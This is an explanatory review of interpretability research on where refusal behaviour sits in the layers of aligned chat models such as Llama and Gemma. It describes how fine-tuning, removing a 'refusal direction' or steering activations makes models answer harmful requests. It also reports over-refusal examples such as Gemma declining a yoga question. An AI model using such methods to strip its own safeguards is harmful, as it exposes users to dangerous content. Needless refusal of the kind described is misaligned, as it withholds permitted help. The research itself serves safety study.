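# Where safety behaviour sits in the layers of aligned language models

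## What does it mean for safety behaviour to sit in particular layers?

Developers train chat models such as Llama and Gemma to refuse harmful requests, for example when a user asks how to rob a bank. These models are stacks of a few dozen blocks of the same design, called layers. Several research groups have reported that a few consecutive layers account for most of this refusal behaviour.

The claim matters in practice because fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 4,000 ordinary examples whose answers all opened with a phrase like "Sure, the answer is". The model's harmful rate, the share of 520 harmful test questions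 it was willing to answer, rose from 5.77% to 42.69%. When the researchers froze seven of the 32 layers, leaving their weights unchanged while the rest trained, the rate after fine-tuning was 6.15%.

The result doesn't show whether the seven layers hold the weights that produce refusals. They may just be the layers that this particular fine-tuning would have damaged, with the weights behind refusal spread more widely. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the findings hold for the far larger commercial systems.

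### How a request passes through the layers

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part), which processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. With h(l) for the vector that leaves layer l at some position:

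h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The MLP's input is the vector after a(l) has been added. The formula omits some rescaling steps. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

Much of the confusion about where safety behaviour sits comes from mixing up weights and activations. The weights are the fixed matrices that training produced. In Llama-type models, each layer has four for attention and three for the MLP. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the values that the weights compute for a particular prompt. Each layer only adds to the stream, so layer 8's contribution is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. A signal that is clear at layer 20 can therefore come from weights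 twelve layers earlier.

Software wraps the user's request in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Attention only reaches backwards, so the positions after the request have access to all of it. Most researchers look at the last of these positions, because the model generates the first token of its reply from there. The template also supplies the last token, so that token is the same for every request. Li and colleagues point out that the vector at that position therefore starts out the same for harmful and harmless requests, and any later difference must come from the layers. The first token of the reply is also informative, because refusals open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use first-token probabilities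 alone to estimate how likely a model is to refuse; for Llama 3, they use only the probability of the token "I".

Refusal depends partly on the template tokens that follow the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, deleted these tokens and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests, down from 96.0%. Qwen2-7B fell from 98.0% to 81.3% and Llama-2-7B from 100% to 85.3%. They also found that residual stream vectors at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the template grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. A claim about a particular layer therefore needs to specify the token position, which is not always the last one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the direction that Arditi and colleagues chose comes from the fifth position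 from the end.

### What safety training adds

A base model is the starting point, a network without safety training. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it on example answers and on human preferences between answers, with refusals of harmful requests among the things they reward. The two models have the same architecture, which allows a direct subtraction of their weights. The safety delta is the difference, for each weight matrix W in layer l:

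ΔW(l) = W(l) of the aligned model − W(l) of the base model

How much of the delta comes from safety training depends on the pair of models compared. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses two pairs. In one, the aligned model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts (requests reworded to avoid a refusal). In the other, the aligned model descends from the instruction-tuned variant of Llama-3.1-8B, so its difference from plain Llama-3.1-8B reflects general instruction training as well as safety training, and subtraction cannot separate the two.

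The refusal direction belongs to the activations. It is a direction in the residual stream along which harmful and harmless requests differ, and which changes refusal when researchers remove it or add it. In the version of Arditi and colleagues, the candidate at layer l is a difference of two averages:

r(l) = mean of h(l) over harmful requests − mean of h(l) over harmless requests

They compute this at every layer and template position and keep the candidate that switches refusal most effectively.

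A network that refused everything would have a harmful rate of zero, but it would also refuse harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the request contains an alarming word. "How to kill the process" is a question about computers, and Zhao and colleagues give the similar case of a user who wants to kill the lights in a room. Zong and colleagues therefore count refusals of benign prompts as well as refusals of malicious ones. An intervention that raises both acts on something less specific than safety.

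### Four senses of "where"

A researcher who says that refusal sits in certain layers may mean any of four things.

- The difference between harmful and harmless requests is readable there. Their vectors fall into separate groups at that layer, and the researcher has only looked, without changing anything.
- Refusal is switchable there. Altering the activations at that layer, for instance by removing the refusal direction, makes the model answer what it would have refused, or the reverse.
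- Refusal is stored there, meaning that the layer's weights are responsible for it. Tests of this alter weights: researchers scale them, delete them, or copy them from the aligned model into the base model, which is called transplantation.
- The layer needs protecting. Refusal survives further fine-tuning only if the layer's weights stay fixed.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented network of ten layers, numbered 1 to 10, shows. Suppose that pretraining on ordinary text has given layer 3 weights that add a signal H to the stream whenever a request is harmful. Pretraining has also given layer 8 weights that turn another signal, R, into the opening words "I cannot", since people decline things often enough in ordinary text. In the base model, nothing connects H with R. Safety training then changes only the weights of layer 5, so that layer 5 adds R whenever H is present.

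In this network, harmful requests are readable from layer 3 onwards in both the base model and the aligned one. Refusal is switchable from layer 5 to layer 7, meaning that removing R from the vector that leaves any of these layers stops the refusal, while removing it earlier or later does nothing. The change made by safety training is stored in layer 5, and copying that layer alone into the base model makes it refuse. Suppose somebody then fine-tunes the aligned model on answers that all begin with "Sure", and the training alters layer 8, which has a safety delta of exactly zero, until R no longer leads to "I cannot". Freezing layer 5 would not have prevented this, but freezing layer 8 would have, provided that the training did not then break the chain at layer 3 or 5 instead.

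Real networks are messier, but experiments have found some of these gaps in them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models lost much of their refusal and began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last request token hardly changed. A layer where the two kinds of request are separated therefore need not be one that makes the model refuse.

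The best-documented mismatch between where something is located in a model and where editing changes it comes from research on stored facts, not safety. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the original vectors at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then edited the MLP weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer. Across 652 facts, editing did not work best at the layers where the answer had recovered most, as would be expected if those layers stored the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location result raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for such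 edits, the correlation between the location result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

Part of the reason may be that the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. An edit that works at almost any layer is poor evidence about any one of them. Refusal differs from a fact about Paris and may be easier to tie to particular layers, but that needs its own test.

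The term "safety layers" can be used in any of the four senses, and Li and colleagues use three of them in turn. They find an approximate range of layers by comparing vectors, adjust its ends by scaling weights, and then freeze it during fine-tuning. They also note that another study from the same year, which looked for safety layers by removing layers and measuring the loss of safety, found entirely different ones in Llama-2-chat. Both results may be right, since the two studies measured different things.

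### Layer numbers and depth

Studies also number layers differently, which matters when comparing their results. Arditi and colleagues label a vector by the layer it is about to enter, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues label it by the layer it has just left. The vector leaving one layer is the vector entering the next, so the same vector can have two layer numbers that differ by one. If one study counts layers from 0 and another from 1, the difference can grow to two or disappear.

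For example, Arditi and colleagues report the direction they chose for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 12. They count from 0 and use the vector entering each layer, so this vector has passed through twelve layers (0 to 11). Zhao and colleagues would also label it 12, because they count from 1 and use the vector leaving each layer. Li and colleagues would label it 11, because they use the leaving vector but count from 0. A difference of one layer matters little for a broad pattern, but it matters when activations are compared with weights, because the weights of layer 12, counted from 0, had no part in producing this vector.

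Models also differ in their number of layers, so layer ranges are usually compared by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model. This assumes that a layer a third of the way through an 18-layer model corresponds to one a third of the way through a 32-layer model. The table gives relative depths for the safety layers of Li and colleagues and for the block of MLP layers that Zong and colleagues found most effective at transferring refusal to a base model. All layer numbers count from 0.

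| Model | Layers in the model | Layers named | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 19–38% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 19–44% | Li and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 34–47% | Li and colleagues |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33–61% | Li and colleagues |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | 28 | 8–11 | 29–39% | Zong and colleagues |
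| saferlhf_ultra_sft (Llama-3.1-8B) | 32 | 8–11 | 25–34% | Zong and colleagues |

Both groups describe their layers as lying in the middle of the network, but only the range for gemma-2b-it includes the halfway point. The other five ranges end before it, and the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct begins less than a fifth of the way in.

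## At which layers do harmful and harmless requests come apart?

The simplest way to look for safety layers is to run harmful and harmless requests through a model and find the layer where their vectors begin to differ. This shows only where the difference can be detected. Li and colleagues, who begin their search this way, conclude that safety training creates the difference, but simple classifiers can also detect it in base models, within the first few layers.

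### Measuring the angle between two requests

Li and colleagues put each of 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests into the same template and recorded the vector at the last token position after every layer. The template ends in a colon, so all 200 vectors are identical before the first layer.

The researchers then drew pairs of requests at random, 500 of each kind. A pair could consist of two harmless requests, two harmful ones, or one of each (a mixed pair). For the vectors u and v of a pair at a given layer, they computed the cosine similarity:

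cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. It is an uneven scale for angles, though: it drops by 0.015 between 0° and 10°, and by 0.158 between 60° and 70°. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the angles themselves. If θ(l) is the angle between the two vectors of a pair at layer l, then

gap(l) = mean of θ(l) over mixed pairs − mean of θ(l) over harmless pairs

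(They subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) The harmless pairs are the baseline. Any two requests differ in content, so the angle between their vectors grows as they pass through the layers. Only the extra angle in mixed pairs could be related to harm.

### Where the gap opens

In all four aligned models, the gap was close to zero in the first few layers, then widened at an increasing rate before levelling off. Li and colleagues used the layers from where the gap opens to where it first levels off as a rough estimate of the safety layers. They mark the levelling-off on a graph, and the end layers they later tested suggest roughly where it lies. Layer numbers in the table count from 0.

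| Model | Layers in the model | Gap opens at layer | Relative depth | End layers tested | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 7 | 22% | 10–14 | 31–44% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 9 | 28% | 12–16 | 38–50% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11 | 34% | 13–17 | 41–53% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 8 | 44% | 9–13 | 50–72% |

The estimate is rough because a cosine reduces thousands of numbers to one, and an average over many pairs cannot place a boundary at an exact layer. When Li and colleagues later adjusted the boundaries by scaling weights, the starting layer moved to 6 in every model except Phi-3. The gap opened and levelled off at largely the same layers with each model's own chat template.

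A gap like this could also arise if harmful requests were more varied than harmless ones. Mixed pairs would then be further apart on average than harmless pairs, even if the two groups overlapped completely. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which analyses pairs in models that take images as well as text, guards against this by requiring the angle in mixed pairs to exceed the angle in both safe pairs and unsafe pairs. The results of Li and colleagues appear to meet this stricter requirement, since mixed pairs differed most in their models and two harmful requests stayed similar through all the layers. The researchers connect this similarity with the stock phrases that open refusals.

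The pattern also holds in models outside the original four. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 500 harmless pairs and 500 mixed pairs, with harmful requests taken from jailbreak attacks. Again the gap was almost zero in the earliest layers, widened steeply from several middle layers onwards, and then stabilised. They regard this as direct evidence of working safety layers. The result shows that the curve appears with more than one set of prompts, but it is the same kind of measurement as before and does not test what the layers do.

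All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. *COSMIC* (2025) reports an unusually high cosine similarity between harmful and harmless requests in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. Harmless requests may be just as similar to one another in that model, so the high similarity alone doesn't mean the gap is small.

### The difference in base models

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on the base models Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and gemma-2b. (Microsoft had not released a base version of Phi-3.) In all three, the curves for harmless and mixed pairs were nearly identical at every layer. The researchers concluded that base models cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that alignment produces the safety layers.

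The first of these conclusions does not hold up. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the same kind of vector, taken at the last position after each layer. A classifier is a small program that learns from labelled vectors to predict the labels of new ones. One was a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, and the other was a small neural network with 100 hidden units. The harmful requests came from three public test sets, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. The researchers kept 30% of the data for testing.

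Before layer 0, both classifiers did little better than guessing. After it, their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few more layers it passed 95%. Results were about the same for base and aligned models. The experiments covered models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so this is one of the few findings on the subject that extend beyond small models.

Zhou and colleagues give exact figures by layer for a harder task on aligned models, in which the classifier had to sort requests into harmless, plainly harmful and jailbreak prompts. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are the results for the linear classifier:

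| Model | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 31.3% | 85.3% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.3% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 31.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 31.3% | 39.1% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The small neural network scored above 97% after layer 0 in every model. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the three kinds of request are almost perfectly separable at layer 2, seven layers before the angle gap appears. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they are separable at layer 3, four layers before the gap appears.

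### How a classifier can succeed when the angles hardly differ

An average angle depends on everything in the two vectors, whereas a classifier can pick out the one direction that matters and ignore the rest. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part common to all requests, a part peculiar to the request, and a class signal of size s, which points one way for harmful requests and the opposite way for harmless ones. Let A and B be the squared lengths of the common part and the peculiar part. Assume that the different parts are nearly perpendicular, and that so are the peculiar parts of any two requests, as random vectors with thousands of entries would be. Then, approximately:

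cosine for two requests of the same class = (A + s²) / (A + B + s²)

cosine for a mixed pair = (A − s²) / (A + B + s²)

With A = B = 100 and s = 1, the angles are 59.8° and 60.5°, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph. But the classifier needs only the coordinate along the signal direction, where the two classes lie 2 units apart. If the peculiar part is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B, it typically moves this coordinate by only 0.16, so the classifier would make almost no mistakes.

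Suppose that training raises s to 5. The angles become 56.3° and 70.5°, so a gap of 14° appears. The classifier's accuracy barely changes, because it was already nearly perfect. Under this explanation, both sets of results are correct, because pretraining supplies a small signal and alignment makes it large compared with everything else in the vector. Alignment might also add a second, larger signal that depends on the first, such as the beginnings of a refusal, which would produce the same angle gap.

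Another result from Zhou and colleagues fits this explanation. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together and uses no labels. In most models, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups only after eight or nine layers, and in base models t-SNE did not separate them well. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the groups separate at about the same layer where the angle gap opens. Both t-SNE and the angle measurement detect a difference only once it is among the larger ones in the data, while the classifiers detect it much earlier.

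So Li and colleagues seem to be right that alignment creates something in the middle layers. It makes the difference between harmful and harmless requests prominent there, but the information needed to tell them apart is already present in earlier layers and comes from pretraining.

### Harm, wording or refusal?

Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and style. A model that represents topics clearly would separate requests about bank robbery from requests about geography, even if it had never learned to refuse. The separation might therefore have little to do with a decision to refuse.

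This objection applies especially to the classifier results, and the best evidence for it comes from a check that Zhou and colleagues ran. They trained their classifiers to tell harmless requests written by GPT-4 from harmless requests written by Claude. The topics were very similar, and the researchers found the two sets hard to tell apart by reading, but accuracy still averaged between 94% and 97% across the layers. The classifiers may have used length, since the GPT-4 requests averaged 9.8 tokens and the Claude requests 13.9. In the main experiment, all of the harmless requests came from these two models and all of the harmful ones from existing test sets, so the classifiers may have learned partly to recognise the source. High accuracy in base models shows that something separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, but the experiment isn't enough to show that it is an ethical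 concept, as Zhou and colleagues claim.

They also gave the harmless requests random labels to check whether their classifiers were powerful enough to fit anything. Accuracy was about 50% in most cases, as expected, but about 66% or 67% for Llama-3 and the Mistral models when the requests were in chat format. The researchers suspect this is because these models compute attention differently. But truly random labels can't be predicted on new data, so a flaw in the test, such as classes of unequal size, seems more likely.

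Li and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own analysis, that the gap might only reflect a difference in how the vectors for harmful and harmless requests are distributed. They reply that such a gap should then be visible from the earliest layers, and it isn't. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the vectors start out identical. A gap that merely reflected topic or wording would therefore also begin at zero, and it could grow late if the layers that make topics prominent came late.

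Their other reply is better. The base models received the same requests and showed no gap, so the gap must depend on something in the training and not on the text alone. But that training includes general instruction training, which might itself make differences of topic more prominent. Ruling this out would require testing harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary harmless requests, then applied them to 100 over-refusal prompts from OR-Bench, a test set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The classifiers mostly labelled these prompts as harmful, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the test with 1,000 requests of each kind. When they compared pairs by layer, harmful requests were also more similar to over-refusal prompts than to ordinary harmless requests. The separation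 between harmful and ordinary harmless requests therefore matches actual harm only loosely.

It is harder to tell whether the classifiers group over-refusal prompts by their wording or by the model's inclination to refuse, because these prompts are chosen for being refused. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 65.2% of the prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 18.8% and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 only 14.5%. If the classifiers put such prompts with the harmful ones even in models that answer most of them, the grouping can't simply reflect the decision to refuse. This evidence is only suggestive, since the 100 prompts in the classifier test may have come from an easier part of the collection.

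The grouping may also change with depth. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted Llama-2-7B-Chat's vectors for harmful requests and over-refusal prompts. The two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 but increasingly mixed in deeper layers. They suggest that this mixing makes it harder for the model to treat the two differently. However, the plots show only the two directions in which the vectors vary most. In a similar plot by Zhang and colleagues, for the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, those two directions accounted for 47% of the variation, so points that overlap in a plot may still be separate in other directions.

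### The three-stage account

Based on where the gap appears, Li and colleagues propose that an aligned model processes a request in three stages: the layers before the safety layers make a preliminary pass over the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the remaining layers analyse the meaning.

The researchers' main evidence is a set of attention maps for Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, which show how much attention each layer gives to each word of a question. They compared pairs of questions such as "How to rob a bank" and "Who is the president of America". Before the safety layers, attention fell mainly on grammatical words like "how" and "the". Within the safety layers, it moved gradually towards words that carry meaning, and in later layers it stayed on the key phrases. The researchers report the same pattern for several other questions.

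They also found that the similarity between two harmless requests varies much more from pair to pair after the safety layers, which may mean that differences in meaning take full effect only then. When they copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its base model, the answers to 100 harmful questions became more coherent and detailed, and the model still showed no tendency to refuse. GPT-4o scored the answers at 3.19 out of 5 on average, up from 1.88. When they instead copied the first half, which includes the safety layers, the average score was 2.03.

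It is odd that, on this account, the model detects malicious intent before it understands the sentence. This would make sense if detection relied on alarming words, and over-refusal suggests that it partly does. But the early layers cannot be as limited as the first stage implies, because Zhou and colleagues' classifiers separate harmful from harmless requests within a few layers. Attention maps show which positions a layer draws on, and even a little attention to the word "rob" could carry enough information. The copying experiment also does not show that understanding comes late, because the later layers may just hold most of what instruction training taught the model about writing a full answer.

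Zhou and colleagues divide the layers differently. In their account, the early layers already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, using what the model learned in pretraining. Alignment then links this distinction, in the middle layers, to the beginnings of a positive or negative reply, and the last layers turn these into the reply's first words. They based this on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words the model would produce if it stopped there. Words such as "sorry" or "sure" typically appeared at around layers 16 to 24 in aligned models but did not appear in base models.

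For Llama-2-7b-chat, that puts the link to refusal entirely after the safety layers that Li and colleagues identified, layers 6 to 14. The two findings may still be compatible. The logit lens can detect a signal only once it is in a form that the output step turns into words, so whatever widens the angle from layer 9 onwards could be the same signal in an earlier form.

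## At which layers can refusal be read and switched?

Adding or removing a refusal direction tests whether the difference between harmful and harmless requests affects the reply, while angles and classifiers only show where the requests differ. Arditi and colleagues ran this test in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the directions they selected came from between 26% and 78% of the way through the network. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly identify later layers, at about 70% to 90%, but they used different measurements, which probably explains much of the gap.

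### Choosing one direction out of many

Arditi and colleagues start with 128 harmful requests from three public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They take the difference r between the two groups' average activations at every layer and template position. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which gives 160 candidates for r.

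They then test each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests. If p is the total probability that the reply starts with one of the model's usual refusal tokens, the refusal score is its log-odds:

refusal score = log(p / (1 − p))

A score of zero means an even chance of refusal. Each candidate receives three numbers:

- the bypass score, which is the average refusal score on harmful requests when the researchers remove the direction;
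- the induce score, which is the average refusal score on harmless requests when they add it;
- the side effect, which is how much removal changes the next-token probabilities on harmless requests, measured as KL divergence (zero when two probability distributions are identical).

The selected candidate is the one with the lowest bypass score among those with an induce score above 0, a side effect below 0.1, and a layer number below 0.8 times the number of layers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the selected candidate has a bypass score of −9.7 and an induce score of 7.7, which correspond to refusal probabilities of about 0.006% for harmful requests and 99.95% for harmless ones.

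The condition on the layer number excludes the last fifth of the network. There is a good reason for this rule: near the output, a direction may only represent a word such as "I", and removing it would stop the model from producing that word without affecting anything more general. However, because of this exclusion, the results cannot show whether the late layers would have worked as well.

These are the selected layers, counted from 0. A position of −1 is the last token of the template.

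| Model | Position | Layer | Layers in the model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −1 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | −1 | 17 | 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | −1 | 23 | 40 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | −1 | 62 | 80 | 78% |
| Yi 6B | −5 | 20 | 32 | 63% |
| Yi 34B | −1 | 37 | 60 | 62% |
| Gemma 2B | −2 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | −1 | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Llama-2 13B | −1 | 26 | 40 | 65% |
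| Llama-2 70B | −1 | 21 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | −5 | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Llama-3 70B | −5 | 25 | 80 | 31% |

The median depth is 56%, roughly the middle of the network, but the spread is wide. Some of that spread may come from the selection rule. In Qwen 72B the selected direction is at layer 62 and the highest layer allowed is 63, so a better direction may lie beyond the cut-off. The selected direction for Llama-3 70B has an induce score of only 0.126, and those for Llama-2 13B and Gemma 7B have side effects of 0.092 and 0.091. Slightly stricter limits would have ruled out all three. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof for such a direction rather than a careful study of how best to extract it.

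The depths seem to vary with the type of training. Arditi and colleagues class the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, and the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning. The average depth is 44% in the first group and 62% in the second. But the groups also differ in developer and training data, so the type of training may not be the cause.

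### Adding at one layer, removing at all of them

Once they had a direction, Arditi and colleagues used it in two ways. To cause refusals, they added r to the residual stream at the layer l* from which it came, at every token position:

h(l*) → h(l*) + r

To prevent refusals, they subtracted whatever part of the vector lay along the direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1:

h → h − (r̂ · h) r̂

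They did this at every token position and every layer, both to the vector entering the layer and again after attention added its output. In each of the 13 models, removal made the model answer harmful requests, and addition made it refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Adding this vector gives some evidence about location, since it shows that the layers from l* onwards can turn the vector into a refusal. Removing the direction gives almost none, because the removal acts on the whole network at once. The direction's layer number is the layer where the researchers estimated it, and the model may form its refusal somewhere else.

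In the invented ten-layer network, layer 3 adds the harm signal H, layer 4 does nothing, and layer 5 responds to H by adding the refusal signal R. A direction extracted after layer 4 would be H. Removing H everywhere would stop refusals because layer 5 would have nothing to respond to. Adding H after layer 4 would make the network refuse a harmless request. H would therefore pass both tests, even though it represents harm and layer 4 plays no part in refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they call refusal directions may instead represent "harm" or "danger".

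*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also adds and removes directions, but treats the results as evidence that the directions are relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal causally depends on them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) chose a direction at layer 11 by how well it separated the two kinds of request. Removing it throughout the network cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so a direction chosen purely by reading can pass the removal test.

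Arditi and colleagues came closer to the source of the signal in Qwen 1.8B by measuring how much each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer's attention part) and each MLP adds along the refusal direction at the last position. The eight heads that added most drew mainly on the request. When the researchers appended a string that makes the model comply, these heads drew on the string instead and added far less. Grouping these contributions by layer would show which layers write the signal, but this analysis covers only one small model and one string.

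A layer number can also come from a rule fixed in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts directions at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of each model's depth, and adds refusal at the first of these. *COSMIC* chooses its layer by comparing activations inside the model, without using the output text. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different layers simply because they chose them by different methods.

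### Where refusal is easiest to read

The deepest layer in the recent results is layer 42 of 48, 88% of the way through Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a large reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied how this model avoids questions about Chinese politics. It often gives an official-sounding answer instead of openly refusing, so the researchers had another model judge five answers to each prompt and combined the verdicts into a score from −1 (complies) to 1 (refuses). At each layer, they measured how far the last vector of the prompt lay along a refusal direction and correlated this with the score. The correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42.

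They conclude that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a signal that arises early can remain in the residual stream through the last layer, and where the correlation peaks then depends on how much unrelated content the other layers have added. Their directions do affect behaviour, since using them to push the activations away from refusal reduced refusals on sensitive Chinese topics from 92.35% to 23.82%. But they chose which layers to change using a score based largely on the correlation, and the most successful setting changed 16 layers at once, so the experiment doesn't compare late layers with early ones.

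Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, also found refusal easiest to read in late layers, but in much smaller models. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict whether the model would refuse. The best layer was 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, about 69% of the way through each model. The AUC, which is the chance that a refused request scores higher than an answered one, was 0.998 and 0.990 respectively. These scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that small differences decide which layer ranks first.

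Up to the middle of the network, classifiers did about as well at the last token of the user's turn as at the last token of the template. From layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 in Qwen3-8B, they always did better at the last template token, by a growing margin. This suggests that information about the refusal collects at that token during the second half of the network, and it agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that vectors there group by whether the model will refuse.

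A layer where refusal is easy to read can still be a poor place to switch it. Miao and colleagues pushed activations along the classifier's direction by one standard deviation and counted refusals of harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate rose from 17.19% to 23.96%, while a random direction gave 15.63%. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 6.25% to 8.85%, and a random direction gave the same figure. Pushing the opposite way in Qwen3-8B gave 8.33% for both directions, so the direction that predicted refusal almost perfectly changed the replies no more than a random one did. The researchers had more success in Qwen3-8B when they pushed only a group of 32 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features. The rate was then 11.72% in one direction and 3.12% in the other. A stronger push along the single direction might also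 have worked, but the classifier result alone did not show how well that direction would switch refusal.

### Changing the activations one layer at a time

Intervening at individual layers gives better evidence about location. Miao and colleagues did so for over-refusal caused by emotional wording, as when a user opens a harmless request with "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety". They estimated how such wording shifts the activations towards refusal and subtracted a multiple of that shift at a single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal fell from 21.35% to 7.29% at layer 22, to 7.81% at an adjacent layer and to 16.15% at the final layer. A single request could account for the difference between the first two results. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 22.91% to 7.29% at layer 25 and to 13.02% at an adjacent layer, but rose to 24.48% at the final one. The final layer is clearly a bad place to intervene.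 Miao and colleagues tested no layers much earlier than these, so layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, might have worked just as well.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They distinguished refusals of harmful requests from refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". At each layer, they switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with one kind of request, and a second model rated from 0 to 5 how far the answers complied.

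Switching off the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Switching off the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at the same layers. Switching off the harm features also raised compliance with questions about the model, by 0.05 at layer 20 and 0.65 at layer 31. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 deals with the wording of refusals more than with the type of request. They also think the differences in how the effects vary by layer favour two separate mechanisms over a single one with two inputs.

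The harm result is consistent with a middle-layer location, since layer 20 is 48% of the way through the model. Only three layers were tested, though, so the harm effect could begin anywhere between layers 10 and 20. The self-reference profile is much less certain. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to 0.55, which includes zero.

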